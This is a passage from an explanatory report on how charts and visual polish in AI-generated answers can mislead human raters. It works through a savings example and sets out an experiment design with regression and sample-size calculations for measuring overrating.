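### Sorting visuals by what they claim

All of these procedures are harder to apply when a chart contains the answer or the mistake. Raters need to see the chart to judge the whole answer, but its appearance can then influence their rating. The solution is to sort visuals by the claims they contain before anyone rates the answer.

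| Type | How to recognise it | Example on a savings page | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoration | Removing it removes no claim | A photograph of a piggy bank | Nothing |
| Restatement | The text makes all the same claims | The answer repeated in large type | That it matches the text and the data |
| New claim | It makes at least one claim that the text doesn't | Doubling times at other interest rates | The claim itself, against data or a source |

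One person sorts the visuals and writes a sentence for each claim that appears in them but not in the text, such as "At 7%, the money doubles in about 10 years". This includes claims from charts that contradict the text. These sentences go into the plain text, so the person judging correctness can assess them without seeing the design.

Sorting works best on parts of a visual, since one infographic may have a decorative icon, a title that restates the text and a line of new data. The sorter also has to watch for unwritten claims, such as those that a shortened axis or a realistic picture of a flooded street can imply. If a part may or may not be decoration, treating it as a claim is safer, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed error.

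Raters can then check the substance with narrow questions. In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 600 AI-made infographics per model with 5,259 yes-or-no questions. The ten question types include decorative elements, titles, axes, whether all the data appear, whether they are in the right order, and whether sizes match the numbers. An unclear result counts as a failure. The best model passed 90% of the questions, but only 49% of its infographics passed every one, because each faced almost nine questions on average. Questions about whether all the data appeared were especially hard, with a pass rate of 21% across the models.

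Checkers should examine charts even when they look clear. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (2026), Panda tested AI agents on ten charts with known flaws and found that how good a chart looked could differ from how honest it was. Panda suggests that agents could pick out charts people will find pleasing or readable, which may need extra scrutiny because they look trustworthy.

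The check also needs the numbers behind the chart, so developers should require AI systems to supply them. If a system can't, the rater should mark the chart's claims as unverified, even if they look plausible.

### One answer from start to finish

Suppose the text of a better reply to the savings question says the money takes a little over 14 years to double. The page also has a piggy-bank photograph, "14 years" in large type, a bar chart of doubling times at 3%, 5% and 7%, and a line chart that rises in a straight line from $1,000 to $2,000 over 20 years.

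The sorter marks the photograph as decoration and the large type as a restatement. In the bar chart, the 5% bar repeats the text, but the other two add new claims, 23.4 years at 3% and 10.2 years at 7%. The line chart also adds claims, since it shows a balance for every year and the text does not. The sorter writes out one of these claims as "After 14 years, the account holds $1,700."

A rater who sees only the original text rightly calls it correct. A second person checks the visual claims by calculation. The doubling time at a rate $r$ is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+r)$, which gives 23.4 years for 3% and 10.2 for 7%, so the bar chart is right. The balance after 14 years is $1,000 × 1.05¹⁴, or about $1,980, so the line chart is wrong.

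The record now contains a correct text, a correct bar chart and a wrong line chart. The developer should set a rule beforehand for whether a whole answer passes. A sensible rule is that an answer fails if any claim relevant to the question is wrong, so this answer fails even though its text is correct. Someone who does not judge correctness scores the design.

It would be risky for a rater to pass the answer by assuming that readers will follow the text rather than the chart. In research described in *Striking a Balance* (2022), when the text drew attention to a minor feature of a chart, readers usually took away a more prominent feature instead. But according to *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions* (2021), a mismatched title can change what people remember of a chart, even when they forget the title. Some readers of the savings page might therefore come away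 thinking the answer is 14 years, and others 20.

The developer can also use the record to repair the answer by replacing the line chart with a correct one. The two versions then differ only in the chart's accuracy, so the pair can be used both as a planted error and as training data for a reward model.

### An experiment to measure overrating

The same materials would support the experiment that is missing from the research on AI answers. It is a version for human raters of the four-version test used on reward models, with an informative chart added. The researcher takes 60 questions with known answers and writes a correct and a wrong answer to each. Both come in three presentations:

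- **Plain:** the text alone.
- **Decorative:** the same text in a designed page, with colour, large type and pictures that make no claims.
- **Informative:** the designed page with a chart that shows the working behind the answer.

For the savings question, this would be the earlier bar chart of each year's interest. The bars rise in the correct answer and stay level in the wrong one. Each chart matches its own text, so raters have to notice for themselves that level bars are a mistake.

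The difference in ratings between the plain and decorative versions measures overrating. The difference between the decorative and informative versions measures what the chart adds, since both have the same page design. Comparing the informative version with the plain one would mix the two effects, because the chart may contain claims that the text doesn't.

Each rater judges answers to 12 questions, two in each of the six combinations, and sees only one version of any question. A computer assigns the versions at random, but so that each gets the same number of judgements. The rater decides whether each answer is correct and gives a confidence from 50% to 100%, while the software records the time taken. The confidence ratings may reveal an effect too small to change many verdicts. If raters accept polished wrong answers faster as well as more often, that would fit the idea that easy reading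 discourages checking.

Raters give their preferences last, so that the side-by-side pages do not reveal the purpose of the study too early. Each rater compares plain and decorative versions of the answers to a few questions they have not yet seen. The researcher can then test whether the designs raters prefer most often are also those in which they most often accept wrong answers.

All raters should receive the same information about who wrote the answers. *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* cites research in which people judged errors more harshly when they attributed them to AI than to a scientist. Raters should also have the same time limit and the same rule about looking things up.

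#### Analysis

The main result is simply the share of wrong answers accepted in the decorative version minus the share accepted in the plain one. A regression can then show whether polish lowered the raters' threshold or their discrimination. With $z$ as defined earlier, the chance $P$ that a rater accepts an answer is

$$z(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 I + \beta_4 CD + \beta_5 CI + u + v$$

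Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is 1 for the decorative version, and $I$ is 1 for the informative version. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for lenient raters and for questions whose answers are easy to believe. A fuller model would also let the effect of decoration vary by rater and by question.

The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the effect of decoration on ratings of wrong answers, so a positive value means that decoration makes raters overrate them. Discrimination, d′, is $\beta_1$ for plain text and $\beta_1 + \beta_4$ for decorated text. Decoration changes the threshold $c$ by $-(\beta_2 + \beta_4/2)$. The invented plain and polished figures near the start would give a $\beta_2$ of 0.51 and a $\beta_4$ of −0.17.

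#### Sample size

Suppose raters accept 40% of plain wrong answers, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5]}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 388 judgements per condition, so about 390 is a reasonable target. All six combinations would need 2,340. Detecting smaller effects takes many more judgements, and a rise from 40% to 45% would need about 1,530 per condition.

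These figures hold only if every judgement is independent, which isn't true when one rater judges several answers. If each rater gives $m$ judgements in a condition, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the requirement grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With two judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the 390 becomes about 430. With six, it becomes 585. Showing every rater all three presentations offsets some of this increase, because a lenient rater is then lenient on both sides of the comparison. But decoration may sway some raters more than others, so the researcher should simulate the planned analysis before settling on a number.

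A reasonable plan would use 240 raters to collect 2,880 judgements, or 480 per combination and eight for each version of each question. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' workers, this would take about 114 hours of rating. Using many questions matters as much as using many raters, since 480 judgements of a single savings answer would show only how people react to that answer.

This plan would be large enough to detect a ten-point rise in the share of wrong answers that raters accept, but not a modest drop in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Detecting the fall in d′ from 1.10 to 0.92 in the invented figures would take roughly 2,100 judgements in each of the four plain and decorative combinations. A study of the planned size could therefore show that raters overrate decorative answers but leave the cause uncertain.

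Published power calculations are also worth checking. Law and colleagues planned for 30 people per condition to detect a medium-sized effect among three groups, but the standard calculation gives about 53. The shortfall didn't matter because their effects were large enough, but an effect of visual polish might well be small.

### Correcting ratings afterwards

Instead of using better procedures, researchers can collect ordinary preferences and adjust them later, either by style control or by retraining the reward model on pairs that teach it to ignore presentation. This costs far less per rating and is the only option for the hundreds of thousands of votes already cast.

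However, adjusting ratings can't recover information that raters never supplied. If polish leads raters to miss the mistake in the savings answer, subtracting points from every polished answer lowers the scores of correct and wrong answers alike, and the data still don't show which are wrong. Adjustment can offset raters' greater willingness to accept polished answers, at least on average, but not a reduced ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It also requires knowing how much of a feature's appeal is bias, and this requirement is the main weakness of style control.

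Adjusting votes for presentation features is therefore preferable when the aim is to rank systems by general preference, the votes already exist, and the features contain no claims, as with bold text. Better rating procedures are worth the extra effort when a developer is collecting new data, someone can check the answers, and mistakes would do harm. They are also preferable whenever charts contain part of the answer, because adjusting for the number of charts doesn't account for whether they are correct.

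A developer with a limited budget could collect plain-text judgements and claim checks for a random sample of answers, then compare them with ordinary votes to estimate how much presentation shifts votes on answers of known accuracy. The developer could use that estimate to adjust the remaining votes, and send answers with new visual claims to human checkers.
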